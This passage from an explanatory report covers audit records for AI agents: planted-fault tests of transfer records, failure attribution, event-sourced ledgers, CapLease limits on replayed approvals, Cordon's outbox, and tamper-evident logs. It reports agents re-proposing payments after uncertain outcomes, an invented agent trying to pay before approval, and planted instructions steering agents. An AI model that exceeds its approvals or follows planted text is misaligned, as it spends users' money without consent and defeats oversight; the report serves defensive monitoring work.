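To test the records, Shah and Kathrotia built a harness layer that produces all eight and used it in 240 multi-step runs. Half of the runs were normal. In the other 120, they planted six kinds of fault, each in 20 runs: hidden instructions with a forged source, constraints dropped in compaction, authority collapse, approvals replayed after a rollback, server caches left in place, and delegated agents that broke permission or labelling rules. They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software.

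| Records available | Faults detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Originating step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, code checks only | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry traces kept no lasting record of approvals, so permitted actions looked suspicious and triggered false alarms. The code checks missed constraints only when a paraphrase dropped them but kept every identifier.

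These scores are biased towards the design under test. The team chose both the faults and the fields, and each kind of fault alters something that one of the fields describes. The tool log also recorded less than the Flight Recorder's eight-field events, which include approvals and the sources behind a call and might have caught more faults.

The team also removed groups of fields to see which ones mattered. The share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between input and output text, to 65.0% without the approval and cache identifiers, and to 83.3% without the before-and-after comparison of rewrites. These losses are 60, 40 and 18 runs, which add up to the 118 runs traced with the full records. This suggests that tracing each planted fault depended on just one group of fields. If so, the links look most valuable because more of the planted faults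 required them, and a different mix of faults would have changed the ranking.

Across 20,000 calls, the average record took up 524 bytes, ranging from 421 for an observation to 711 for an action. Even compaction, the slowest transfer, added less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The model-based checks take far longer. Wang and colleagues' constraint extractor took up to 12.93 seconds for a conversation of about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) with hundreds of user messages, but only 0.03 seconds when there was a single message.

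Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the system still needs testing on agents in production, and that nobody has measured how well the constraint check works on real failures. They suggest adopting it in stages. A firm would first record actions and approvals, much as a gateway does, then add source labels, then the records of summaries and merged memories, and finally the link between rollbacks and the server. The clerk's firm may want to add the records of summaries earlier, because an instruction can be lost without an attack.

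### Finding the step that went wrong

Without such records, an investigator has to infer the origin of a failure from the transcript. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how hard this is. They collected 184 failures from systems in which several agents work together, and three experts marked the decisive error in each, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts spent 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automated methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%.

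Newer models do better on the same collection, known as Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic could find the faulty step. The models found it in 43% to 52% of short transcripts, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of longer ones, which average 29 steps, fewer than a payment run of sixty invoices would take.

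Tracing how information passes between steps also helps locate errors. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follow errors along those links. This method found the exact step at fault in 48.9% to 52.7% of the Who&When failures, depending on the model, compared with 39.1% to 43.5% for the best rival method. Their system has to infer the links from the transcript. Shah and Kathrotia's records would supply them directly, so there is good reason to expect the records to help.

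It is harder to say how much these records would help, because planted errors seem to be easier to find than natural ones. Deng and colleagues also used Who&When Pro, a later collection whose creators inserted the errors deliberately. When they simply showed a model the whole transcript and asked for the faulty step, it was right for 15% to 18% of the natural failures and 68% to 72% of the planted ones. Planting may not explain the whole gap, because the collections differ in other ways and Pro accepts more than one answer for some failures. But the gap is about 50 points, large enough that Shah and Kathrotia's 98.3% should not be compared directly with the 14.2% from 2025. Shah and Kathrotia could not test their records on Who&When, because its transcripts omit the internal transfers, so there is no comparable result yet for natural failures.

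## The case for building the record into the system's state

A gateway or harness layer writes its records alongside the action, so a payment can still go through without an entry if the recorder fails or an engineer connects a tool that bypasses it. Another approach is to make the entry a step in the action itself. The software stores a transition, such as "transfer 31 goes from approved to executed". Only a stored transition can change the transfer's status or release the request to the bank, so the payment does not happen if the software cannot write the entry.

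### Ledgers, write-ahead logs and stored events

Double-entry bookkeeping has long worked in a similar way. Each transaction changes two accounts by the same amount. Paying a supplier $500 reduces both the firm's cash and what it owes by $500, and if a clerk enters only one side, the books do not balance. UT Austin's *The Clark-Wilson Model*, a lecture on a 1987 model of commercial security, gives a related check for a bank. The funds at the start of the day, plus deposits, minus withdrawals, should equal the funds at the end.

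Before a database changes its stored data, it records the change in a *write-ahead log* in permanent storage. If the power fails halfway through, the database reads the log on restart, completes the transactions that had committed and undoes the rest. ARIES, a recovery method from 1992, works this way, and *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws on ARIES in its design for agents.

With *event sourcing*, an application computes its current state from a stored sequence of events. Fowler (2005), in *Event Sourcing*, points out that an ordinary log could supply the same history. Event sourcing adds a guarantee that every change begins as an event, so a firm can discard the current state and rebuild it, or compute the state at any earlier moment. Microsoft's *Event Sourcing Pattern* makes the store of events the system of record, whereas Fowler also allows a firm to use the current state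 as the system of record and keep the events for audit.

### A balance and a rejected transfer

In an invented example, a firm's own ledger holds six events for one account. The software computes the last two columns from the events.

| Event | Status of transfer 31 | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening deposit of $3,000 | None | $3,000 |
| 2. Customer pays $700 | None | $3,700 |
| 3. Agent proposes transfer 31, $500 to a supplier | Proposed | $3,700 |
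| 4. Agent asks to execute transfer 31; code rejects the request | Proposed | $3,700 |
| 5. Manager approves transfer 31 | Approved | $3,700 |
| 6. Bank confirms transfer 31 | Executed | $3,200 |

The balance is $3,000 + $700 − $500 = $3,200. If someone edits the stored balance to $3,900, the next rebuild will produce $3,200 and expose the edit, unless that person also altered the events.

At event 4, the agent tried to move the transfer straight from proposed to executed. The firm's code requires approval in between, so it rejected the request and left the status unchanged. It still stored the attempt, because an auditor may want to know that the agent tried to pay before anyone had approved the transfer.

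The form of an event determines whether the firm can reverse it. Fowler contrasts "add $10 to Martin's account" with "set Martin's account to $110". The firm can reverse the first by subtracting $10, but the second doesn't record the earlier balance. An event that sets a value should therefore also store the value it replaced.

A rebuild must not send the supplier another $500. Fowler would route all external calls through a gateway that holds them back during a rebuild. The application also needs to store the responses it receives from external systems. If it converted a payment at the exchange rate of 5 December, a rebuild on 20 December has to use that same rate.

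In an agent, the model's replies also come from outside. Nakajima stores each reply under a hash of the full request, so the software can look it up when rebuilding a run instead of calling the model again. His demonstration produced 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and each claim in the final memo links back to its evidence and to the model request behind it. The demonstration ran offline on recorded responses, so it shows that the software can rebuild a run, but not how the design performs with live systems.

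Replaying a long history takes time, so Fowler suggests starting from a recent snapshot. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* describes a similar method: the agent loads a saved base state and replays the stored events. In *L3M*, only one process can write to the log. On each pass, it works out which tasks are due and stores them before starting them. If the program stops at any point, the next pass finds the unfinished work.

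Event sourcing takes more effort than adding a log to an existing program. Fowler acknowledges that many people find the style awkward, and warns that features such as correcting a past event and recomputing everything after it are very hard to add later. According to arc42's *event sourcing*, a plain audit log is cheaper if a firm needs the history only for compliance and never computes state from it. A firm might therefore reserve event sourcing for approvals and payments, where a mismatch between the record and the state costs money.

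### One confirmation and two payments

The rules above prevent the agent from executing transfer 31 twice, but they do not prevent it from submitting the same payment again as transfer 32. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this repeated use of one approval *semantic replay*.

In their example, a user confirms a single $500 transfer, and the system issues a single-use token to authorize it. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent has no confirmation that the money moved, so it asks again, gets a new token and sends another $500.

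Xu and colleagues prevent this with CapLease, which keeps a lasting record of each *authorisation instance*. An authorisation instance has three parts:

- The action, which CapLease identifies by the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the target, such as a bank account.
- The confirmation, a specific authenticated event in which the user agreed to that action.
- The budget, the number of times the action may happen. For the $500 transfer, this is one.

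The instance does not include the agent's session or the program that makes the call, so restarting the agent or handing the job to another agent creates no new budget. If the user means to send $500 twice, she has to confirm twice or agree to a budget of two.

CapLease divides the budget into slots, one for each permitted execution. A slot starts as *Issued*, becomes *Prepared* when CapLease admits the call for execution, and becomes *Committed* when a matching receipt comes back. The table compares the same transfer under the two systems.

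| Step | Single-use tokens | CapLease |
|---|---|---|
| User confirms the transfer | System issues token 1 | Ledger stores one record with one slot, Issued |
| Agent requests the transfer | Token 1 is spent; bank pays $500 | Slot becomes Prepared and gets a key; bank pays $500 |
| Acknowledgement gets lost | Agent does not know the outcome | Slot stays Prepared |
| Agent asks again | System issues token 2 | Ledger returns the existing record |
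| Request reaches the bank | Bank pays another $500 | Bank recognises the key and returns the first result; slot becomes Committed |

CapLease has to store the Prepared state before it contacts the bank, because its ledger and the bank's cannot update in one all-or-nothing step. If it waited, a crash could leave a payment with no record of its admission. Preparation is atomic, so if eight copies of the agent try to use the same slot at once, only one succeeds. A user can revoke an approval only until its slot becomes Prepared, because after that the transfer may already have happened.

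### Why the bank has to cooperate

Xu and colleagues express the guarantee as a chain of inequalities:

effects ≤ admissions ≤ issues ≤ budget

Here, issues are the slots that CapLease makes available, admissions are the slots it lets through for execution, and effects are the payments the bank makes. Issues cannot exceed the budget, because the ledger allows only one record for each pair of action and confirmation and counts its slots. Admissions cannot exceed issues, because each slot can become Prepared only once.

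CapLease cannot by itself enforce the remaining inequality, between effects and admissions. Suppose the harness crashes after the bank has paid but before the receipt arrives. On restart, CapLease finds a Prepared slot and has to send the request again, since the first one may never have reached the bank. It sends the same *idempotency key*, an identifier that makes a repeated request return the first result instead of acting again. If the bank ignores the key, it pays twice on a single admission. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with a test system that ignored keys and produced duplicates. A firm whose bank does not accept idempotency keys would need to look for the first payment in the bank's records before retrying.

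### How often agents ask twice

Xu and colleagues tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions and left the agent uncertain about the outcome in one of four ways. Across 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58.0% after a lost acknowledgement, 46.0% after a timeout, 31.0% after an ambiguous result and 24.0% after a delegation or restart. Single-use tokens allowed a fresh authorisation every time. The team created an uncertain outcome in every run, so these figures show how agents respond to uncertainty, not how often duplicate payments occur in practice.

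The team also killed and restarted the software in 12,000 test schedules covering twelve points of failure. They found no excess admissions and, when the receiving system honoured the key, no duplicate effects. The complete path from Issued to Committed took 0.92 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

A second version kept the same records on a server and gave the agent only a reference to them. It prevented duplicates just as well, so the protection comes from the lasting count rather than the token's format. A signed payment mandate would presumably need such a count too.

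CapLease limits how often an approved action can happen, but another component has to decide whether to approve it. In a test of 282 workflows, three existing permission checkers stopped most unauthorised first actions but let every fresh reissue through. CapLease's controls alone stopped the reissues but let through every unauthorised first action, and combining them with a permission check stopped both.

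The combination also depends on correct descriptions of the tools and of where information came from. With correct descriptions, none of 9,584 security test cases led to an unsafe execution. The rate of unsafe executions rose to 97.1% when the team labelled tools that change something as read-only, to 94.1% when it labelled outside text as coming from the user, and to 1.5% when it left out the organisation's policy. Signing the labels does not correct a mistake made by whoever wrote them, and the ledger would then limit the uses of an approval that the firm should never have accepted.

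When the system rejects a call, the agent also needs to know what to do next. In 100 tasks under attack, agents completed 9 safely when the system simply refused a call, 37 when it returned structured feedback, and 55 when the agent replanned using the reason for the refusal. The record of a rejected transition should therefore include the reason, both for the agent and for anyone who reads the log later.

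### Reconciliation with the bank

Suppose the firm with the $3,200 balance had used single-use tokens, and its $500 transfer went through twice. The acknowledgement of the first payment got lost, so the firm's log contains only the second. Every transition in the log is valid, and a rebuild still gives $3,200, but the bank's ledger shows $2,700.

*Reconciliation* means comparing the firm's records with the system of record and explaining each difference. For a payment, several combinations of the two records are possible.

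| Firm's log | Bank's ledger | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | Matching debit | Mark the payment as reconciled |
| Executed | No debit | Ask whether the bank rejected or delayed the payment |
| Approved, not executed | Matching debit | Record the execution and do not retry |
| No corresponding entry | Debit | Look for a duplicate or a payment made outside the system |

Comparing only the closing balances would reveal the missing $500 but not its cause. It could also miss two errors that cancel out, such as a duplicate $500 payment and an unrecorded $500 deposit. The firm therefore has to match individual payments, which is much easier if both sides store the same idempotency key or bank reference.

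Since the bank's ledger prevails, the firm should correct its own log by adding an event rather than editing an old one. An auditor can then see that the firm believed it had $3,200 on Monday evening and discovered the duplicate on Tuesday. This matters if the agent approved other payments on Monday night assuming the money was there.

### Planned, applied and observed state

In infrastructure, the log can also differ from the actual state of the system. Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud infrastructure, computes a plan of changes, applies it once an operator accepts it, and stores its record of the result in a state file. The *planned state* is the set of values the change should produce. The *applied state* is what the tool reports it has set, and the *observed state* is what an operator or tool finds by reading the system again. *Drift* is any difference that develops between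 the state file and the observed state.

Suppose an agent raises a database's memory limit during an outage, and an engineer later changes it by hand.

| Time | Event | Recorded limit | Observed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Agent plans to raise the limit from 8 GB to 16 GB | 8 GB | 8 GB |
| 02:05 | Agent applies the plan | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| 03:10 | Engineer lowers the limit to free memory for another service | 16 GB | 12 GB |
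| 04:00 | Scheduled check reads the limit | 16 GB | 12 GB |

The log entry "limit set to 16 GB, success" is accurate but no longer describes the database. To reconstruct what happened that night, an investigator needs the value before the change, the plan someone approved, the value the tool applied, and a later, timestamped reading. Recording the old value also lets the team restore it if 16 GB turns out to be a mistake. The applied and observed states can also differ from the start, as when an agent raised a search limit to 20,000 but users still saw 100 results.

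It is less obvious here which record should prevail. The database is using the observed value, but somebody approved the planned one. Kubernetes repeatedly compares the declared settings with what is running and automatically changes the running system to match. A similar loop for the memory limit would overwrite the engineer's fix and might bring down the other service. Such a correction is itself a state transition, so its record should include both values and the rule that triggered it.

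A plan can also go out of date between approval and execution. Chen and colleagues address this for file changes with a *commit manifest*, which lists the changes, deletions and outgoing actions that are about to take effect. Their system applies the file changes only if the prepared files still match the manifest. An equivalent check for the memory limit would read the current value just before applying the plan and stop if it was no longer 8 GB.

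### Checkpoints and changes that commands do not reveal

A *checkpoint* is a saved state that a system can return to. Many agent frameworks save only part of the system's state. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), checkpoints in two popular frameworks, LangGraph and LangChain, save the agent's logical state but cannot undo the effects of commands on the operating system.

To test how much this matters, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, interrupted agents once per task at a random point, restored them and checked whether the task still succeeded. On command-line tasks, restoring only the conversation worked 8–13% of the time, and restoring the files too raised this to 28–42%. Running programs and data in memory were still missing, so a later command might try to reach a server that was no longer running. Their system, also called Crab, restores these as well and succeeded every time.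 The team tested it on replayed runs that had originally succeeded, so the result measures recovery rather than the agent's skill.

The same work shows why a record of commands cannot replace a record of changes. About 60% of the agents' tool calls were shell commands. A command that runs a Python script might rewrite files, start a lasting process or print some text, and the call looks the same in each case. Only 5.3% of 12,483 shell commands contained the symbol that redirects output, for instance into a file. Crab therefore monitors the operating system directly and checks after each turn which files and processes have changed.

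More than 75% of turns changed nothing that a recovery would need, so before-and-after records add much less overhead than it might seem. Saving everything after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long when 96 agents shared a machine, whereas Crab stayed within 1.9% of the normal running time despite one crash per task. Crab saves the changes while the model writes its next reply and holds that reply back until the save is complete, so the agent cannot move on from a state that has not been stored.

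However, Crab's records would not be sufficient for an audit. Crab keeps only the net change since the last checkpoint, so it ignores a file that an agent creates and deletes between checkpoints. That is sensible for recovery, which doesn't need to restore a deleted file. But if the agent had filled the file with customer data and uploaded it before deleting it, an investigator would want a record of the file.

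### Effects that cannot be undone

Restoring a checkpoint does not reverse a payment or recall an email. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) concludes that even broad checkpoints cannot recover external state or lasting effects. The restored agent may then repeat an action because its history ends before that action.

Durable workflow engines such as Temporal reduce this risk by storing the result of each completed step and reusing it after a crash. The lost-acknowledgement problem remains for a step that was in progress when the crash happened. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) proposes a machine-checked contract for how the software that stores workflows should save, interrupt and resume them.

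*ACRFence* (2026) describes a separate log of irreversible tool calls. When a restored agent makes such a call, a language model compares it with the logged one. If they mean the same thing, the agent gets the recorded response and the call doesn't run again. If the recipient or amount has changed, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. Using a model avoids writing matching rules for every tool, but a mistake by the model could let a duplicate through. CapLease relies on rules written for each tool. In tests on pairs of calls that were written differently but had the same effect, those rules reduced the share that escaped matching from 13.9% to 0.9%.

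Chen and colleagues designed Cordon to delay irreversible effects until it has checked the whole job. In their example, an agent investigates an outage by reading logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message to the team. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they could send the key to everyone in the channel. Cordon makes the file changes in a separate copy and holds the message in an *outbox* while it checks the chain from the logs to the message. If the check passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the message. Otherwise it discards both and keeps a record of the decision.

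On 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent broke policy every time, while Cordon stopped all 45 violations before they took effect. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. The team designed the workflows around risks that appear only across several steps, the kind Cordon looks for, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how well it handles other risks. When a reviewer approved every risky action, the average task took 22.7% longer.

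Cordon also undoes local changes more thoroughly than a standard restore with Git, the version-control tool. In 15 trials, Cordon removed every leftover change and the task resumed correctly each time. The Git restore left a median of 73 differences and never allowed the task to resume, because Git ignored files it was not tracking.

Cordon relies on its records to handle effects that have already left the outbox. After a crash, it resends a message or payment only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. If the outcome is unclear, it marks the job for audit or *compensation*, a new action that makes up for the old one, such as asking a supplier to return a duplicate payment. The log should show the compensation as a separate event, since the supplier may refuse or take weeks to return the money.

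These protections cover only tools whose effects Cordon can observe. It either blocks unsupported plugins or records that an action went outside its control. An agent can leave an email in the outbox and keep working, but if its next step depends on the bank's response to a payment, the payment has to go out before Cordon can check the rest of the job.

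## The case for records that outsiders can verify

A firm can keep thorough records of its agent's actions and still be unable to convince outsiders that those records are accurate. In a hypothetical case, a retailer's agent asks a freight company's agent to move a shipment, and the freight company later bills $9,000 for express delivery. The retailer says it approved standard delivery at $6,000, and its log contains that approval. The freight company's log contains an approval for express. Each company keeps its log on its own servers and could have edited it, so neither log settles the dispute.

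Bindschaedler and colleagues use a dispute of this kind to argue that a third party should be able to check an agent's audit trail without trusting either operator. The tamperer could be an intruder who took over a server or the operator itself, which has money at stake. Although cryptography cannot stop an operator from altering its own files, it can expose the alteration to anyone who holds a small piece of evidence from before the change.

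### A hash chain over four records

That evidence is usually a hash, or fingerprint, of one or more records. A program computes the hash from bytes, and two programs can store the same record as different bytes. One may write an amount as 9000 and the other as 9000.0, or they may order the fields differently. The hashes would differ, and an accurate copy would look like a forgery. The recorder therefore needs a fixed *serialisation*, a rule that gives each record exactly one sequence of bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a strict form of CBOR, a compact binary format. Sharif keeps the more familiar JSON but requires one standard way of writing it, because a log written another way would fail its checks on someone else's system.

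The freight company's original log might have looked like this as a hash chain, with invented hashes cut to four characters (real ones have 64).

| Record | Contents | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00, retailer's agent asks for a quote on shipment 88 | None | 4f1a |
| 2 | 10:04, freight agent quotes $6,000 standard, $9,000 express | 4f1a | b27c |
| 3 | 10:09, retailer approves standard at $6,000 | b27c | 90de |
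| 4 | 10:10, freight agent books express at $9,000 | 90de | 6a35 |

Suppose the freight company discovers its mistake and changes record 3 to "retailer approves express at $9,000". The hash of record 3 is no longer 90de, but record 4 still contains 90de, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting record 3 or swapping it with record 2 also creates a mismatch.

Changing record 4 doesn't break the chain, because no later record contains its hash. The freight company can also change record 3 and put record 3's new hash into record 4, and the whole chain will still verify. The retailer can detect either change only if it kept 6a35, the hash of the original record 4.

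*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) addresses a related problem, in which an intruder takes over the machine that keeps the log. The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the method in full. The machine shares a starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere. It authenticates each entry with the current key, derives the next key with a one-way function, and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over at entry 500 can learn the current key but cannot work out the earlier ones, so he cannot forge earlier entries. He can delete them, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion the next time the two machines connect. To prevent deletion, the firm would need write-once hardware or a paper printout.

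This method would help the retailer only if someone other than the freight company ran the trusted computer, because whoever holds the starting key can compute every later key and forge the entire log.

A chain also protects only the data that goes into the hash. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a format for agent logs that computes each entry's hash from seven fields, including the tool's name, the cost and the time, but not the tool's inputs or outputs. An operator could therefore change the account number in a payment call, and the log would still pass verification. The optional signature would not reveal the change, since it covers only the hashes. Stone nevertheless claims in the draft that a change to any field is detectable. A wary auditor should read the hash formula first, then check the log with a separate copy of the verification script, because the format packs the script into the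 same archive as the log.

### Trees and published roots

An auditor checking a long hash chain has to go through every record between the disputed one and the hash she trusts. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that proving one event's place in a log of 80 million events might take 800 MB of data with a chain. Their tree-based structure needed 3 KB.

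A *Merkle tree* hashes the records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the *root*, remains. For the freight log, the root combines one hash for records 1 and 2 with another for records 3 and 4. To prove that record 3 belongs to the batch, the freight company provides the record and an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The retailer hashes record 3, combines the result with each of the two supplied hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root.

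Doubling the batch adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for one record in a batch of 100 needs seven hashes, since 2⁷ = 128 is the first power of two that is at least 100. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 224 bytes, and the auditor does not need to see the other 99 records.

The Flight Recorder closes a batch, which it calls an epoch, every 100 events. It then combines the new Merkle root, M, with the result for the previous epoch:

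Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next value of R no longer matches. The recorder publishes each R on a public blockchain with a pointer to the previous one. The events stay with the operator.

Publishing the root makes it possible to catch a *fork*, a second version of history that shares its beginning with the first, such as the freight company's rewritten log. The company could show the original log to its insurer and the rewritten one to the retailer, and both would pass verification, but only one can match the published root.

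Websites already depend on records that outsiders can verify. Certificate Transparency keeps public logs of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and major browsers require evidence that a certificate has been submitted to these logs. Work on it began in 2011, after an attack on DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates. Domain owners can check the logs for certificates they never requested.

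It may be that nobody checks the roots an agent publishes. Crosby and Wallach argue that "tamper-evidence requires auditing", because an operator that knows nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught. They want anyone who adds an event to pass the resulting root to independent auditors immediately, and at least one of those auditors has to be honest. To give people a reason to check, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the operator put down a deposit, which anyone who proved that it had tampered could claim.

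### Detection rates and overhead

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers on an artificial log of 10,000 events. They made each kind of alteration at ten positions, including the last two, and found no false alarms.

| Alteration | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and published root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
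| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain failed to detect a change at one position in ten, the final entry. The tree detected that change because the recorder had already saved the entry's hash when it closed the batch. The team detected the forks only by comparing them with roots published outside the operator's control.

The percentages follow almost directly from the design, and the team ran each detection test only once, so the results are best read as confirmation that the code works. They also depend on what evidence survives. If an intruder cuts off the end of the log, an investigator needs a copy from another machine to detect the missing entries.

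The paper's abstract overstates the slowdown. It reports that the full system "adds" about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) per event, but that is the total time. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds with every layer and 20.3 as plain JSON, so the increase is 27.3. The full system also uses a faster binary format, which took only 6.0 microseconds on its own. Hashing and the other integrity steps therefore add about 42 microseconds, and the faster format offsets a third of that. The storage figure has the same problem, since 512 bytes is the total for an event and the increase over plain JSON is 240.

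Closing a batch is slower. About one event in a hundred waited roughly 30 milliseconds while the recorder built and signed the blockchain transaction. In production, a firm could send that transaction in the background.

### What it costs to publish a root

The team estimates that publication costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. They used Ethereum, a blockchain that measures work in units called *gas*. Users pay a fee per unit in gwei, which are billionths of the currency ether. Publishing one root used an average of 91,800 gas on a test network. The team assumed a fee of 0.01 gwei per gas and a price of $2,500 per ether.

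- Each root costs 91,800 × 0.01 = 918 gwei, or 0.000000918 ether.
- At $2,500 per ether, that is $0.002295.
- With 100 events per batch, 100,000 events need 1,000 roots, which cost $2.295.

Only the gas was measured. The fee is typical of a *layer 2* network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on the main blockchain in batches. The same roots would cost $6,885 on the main blockchain, where the team assumed a gas price of 30 gwei.

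Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for tampering, because an operator can rewrite a batch until its root is public. If the agent produces one event per second, a batch of 100 takes 100 seconds to fill. Using batches of 10 cuts this to 10 seconds but raises the price to $22.95, while using batches of 1,000 lowers the price to 23 cents but extends the time to about 17 minutes. An agent that makes only ten calls an hour would take ten hours to fill a batch of 100, so a firm that makes payments should also close batches on a timer. An operator might still deliberately delay publishing a root while it decides which version of the batch suits it, and only someone monitoring the publication schedule would notice.

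### Cheaper witnesses

A blockchain is one of several places to store evidence, and the others may be simpler. They differ mainly in who an outsider has to trust.

| Method | What happens | Who the outsider must trust | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The storage system refuses changes to saved entries | Whoever administers the storage | Internal audits |
| Signed digests | The operator or its cloud provider regularly signs a hash of the log | The holder of the signing key | The signer has no stake in the dispute, or the other party receives each digest promptly |
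| Timestamping authority | An outside body signs a hash together with the time | The authority | Both parties accept the authority |
| Transparency log | An independent body adds the hash to a log that others can inspect | The log's operator and those who monitor it | The parties have agreed on a log |
| Public blockchain | A distributed network stores the hash | That the network stays available and its history stays final | The parties have no intermediary in common |

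These methods also differ in how they deal with forks, where an operator keeps two versions of the same log. A timestamping authority confirms that a hash existed at a certain time but need not publish it, so an operator could obtain timestamps for both versions and later produce the more convenient one. Signed digests have the same weakness if only the operator holds them. Write-once storage may be weaker still, because many products enforce the write-once rule only in software on ordinary disks, and an administrator with full access may be able to bypass it.

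Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed on an intermediary. The other party still has to know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. Otherwise the operator could publish two histories from two accounts and reveal only one. The blockchain doesn't store the events, so someone has to keep them and make them available. The team did not build or test any of the alternatives, so their measurements cannot show that a blockchain works better than a timestamping service.

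Companies that deal with each other regularly can protect their logs even more cheaply by cross-linking them. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that do this by sending each other their latest hash and recording the exchange. If the freight company had sent the retailer a hash after each booking, the retailer would now hold 6a35 and could prove that record 3 had changed, without a blockchain or outside authority. Cross-linking is probably the place to start for two firms that already exchange invoices.

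### Showing one record without the rest

The retailer may need to see record 3, but the freight company has good reason to withhold the prices it charges other customers. The Flight Recorder encrypts the full details of each event and stores them separately from a short record that contains their hash. A master key produces a key for each epoch, and the epoch key, combined with an event's ID, produces a key for that event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot use them to work out the others.

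She decrypts each event, checks that its hash matches the one in the short record, and uses the inclusion proof to connect that record to the published root. The operator therefore cannot substitute a more favorable event. But it chooses which keys to hand over, so she should use the sequence numbers to identify the events it left out and ask about them.

Some details, such as the tool's name and the time, are visible without a key. A court could also order the operator to hand over the epoch key, which opens all 100 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the scheme as suitable for cooperative audits and leave stronger protection to future work.

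### Signed mandates for agent payments

Paying through an agent involves several organisations, so each can sign its own part of the record. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies how to do this in AP2, which Google announced in September 2025. Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to buy running shoes. The agent assembles a basket, and the merchant signs it. The customer then reviews the basket and the payment on a *trusted surface*, a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than by a language model.

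Her approval produces two signed *mandates*. The Checkout Mandate authorises the purchase and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate authorises the payment and goes to the companies that handle it, such as the provider of her card details, the card network and the merchant's payment processor. The hash of the merchant's signed basket ties both mandates to that basket, so nobody can attach her payment approval to a different one.

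If the customer is away, the agent can act on conditions she approved in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying shoes when the price drops below $100. The customer signs "open" mandates that contain her conditions and identify the agent's key. When the agent finds a match, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check them against her conditions.

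| Signed item | Signer | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket | Merchant | The merchant offered these items at this price | Whether the customer wanted them and whether they arrived |
| Closed mandates, customer present | Customer | Her key approved this basket and payment | Whether she understood them, and whether she was the one using the key |
| Open mandates, customer absent | Customer | She set these conditions for an agent with this key | Whether the conditions express what she wanted |
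| Closed mandates, customer absent | Agent | The agent's key approved a basket that the recipients can check against the conditions | Why the agent chose it, and whether planted text influenced the choice |
| Payment receipt | Merchant's payment processor | The processor accepted or rejected the payment mandate | Whether the merchant delivered the goods |

AP2 also lets a recipient rely on a signature from a listed, trusted agent provider instead of a credential that belongs to the customer. Her bank then has to take the provider's word that she approved the transaction, and the provider may be a party to the dispute.

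Many requests are vaguer than a price limit. The same documentation describes a customer who wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price, but people could disagree about whether row 15 is close. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), American Express intends to cover eligible customers for an agent's mistakes if the agent has sent it the customer's authenticated instructions. The company warns that it may not accept claims based on subjective wishes, such as a request for the "best" product.

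A signature also does not show how often an agent has used it. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, but it also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so merchants and payment companies would need a shared count of uses, much like the one CapLease keeps for each approval. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, released a draft framework in September 2026 to address this. Recurring purchases and running budgets may need a shared record of what the customer has authorised and what remains, which EMVCo calls "Intent Services". According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange this information today.

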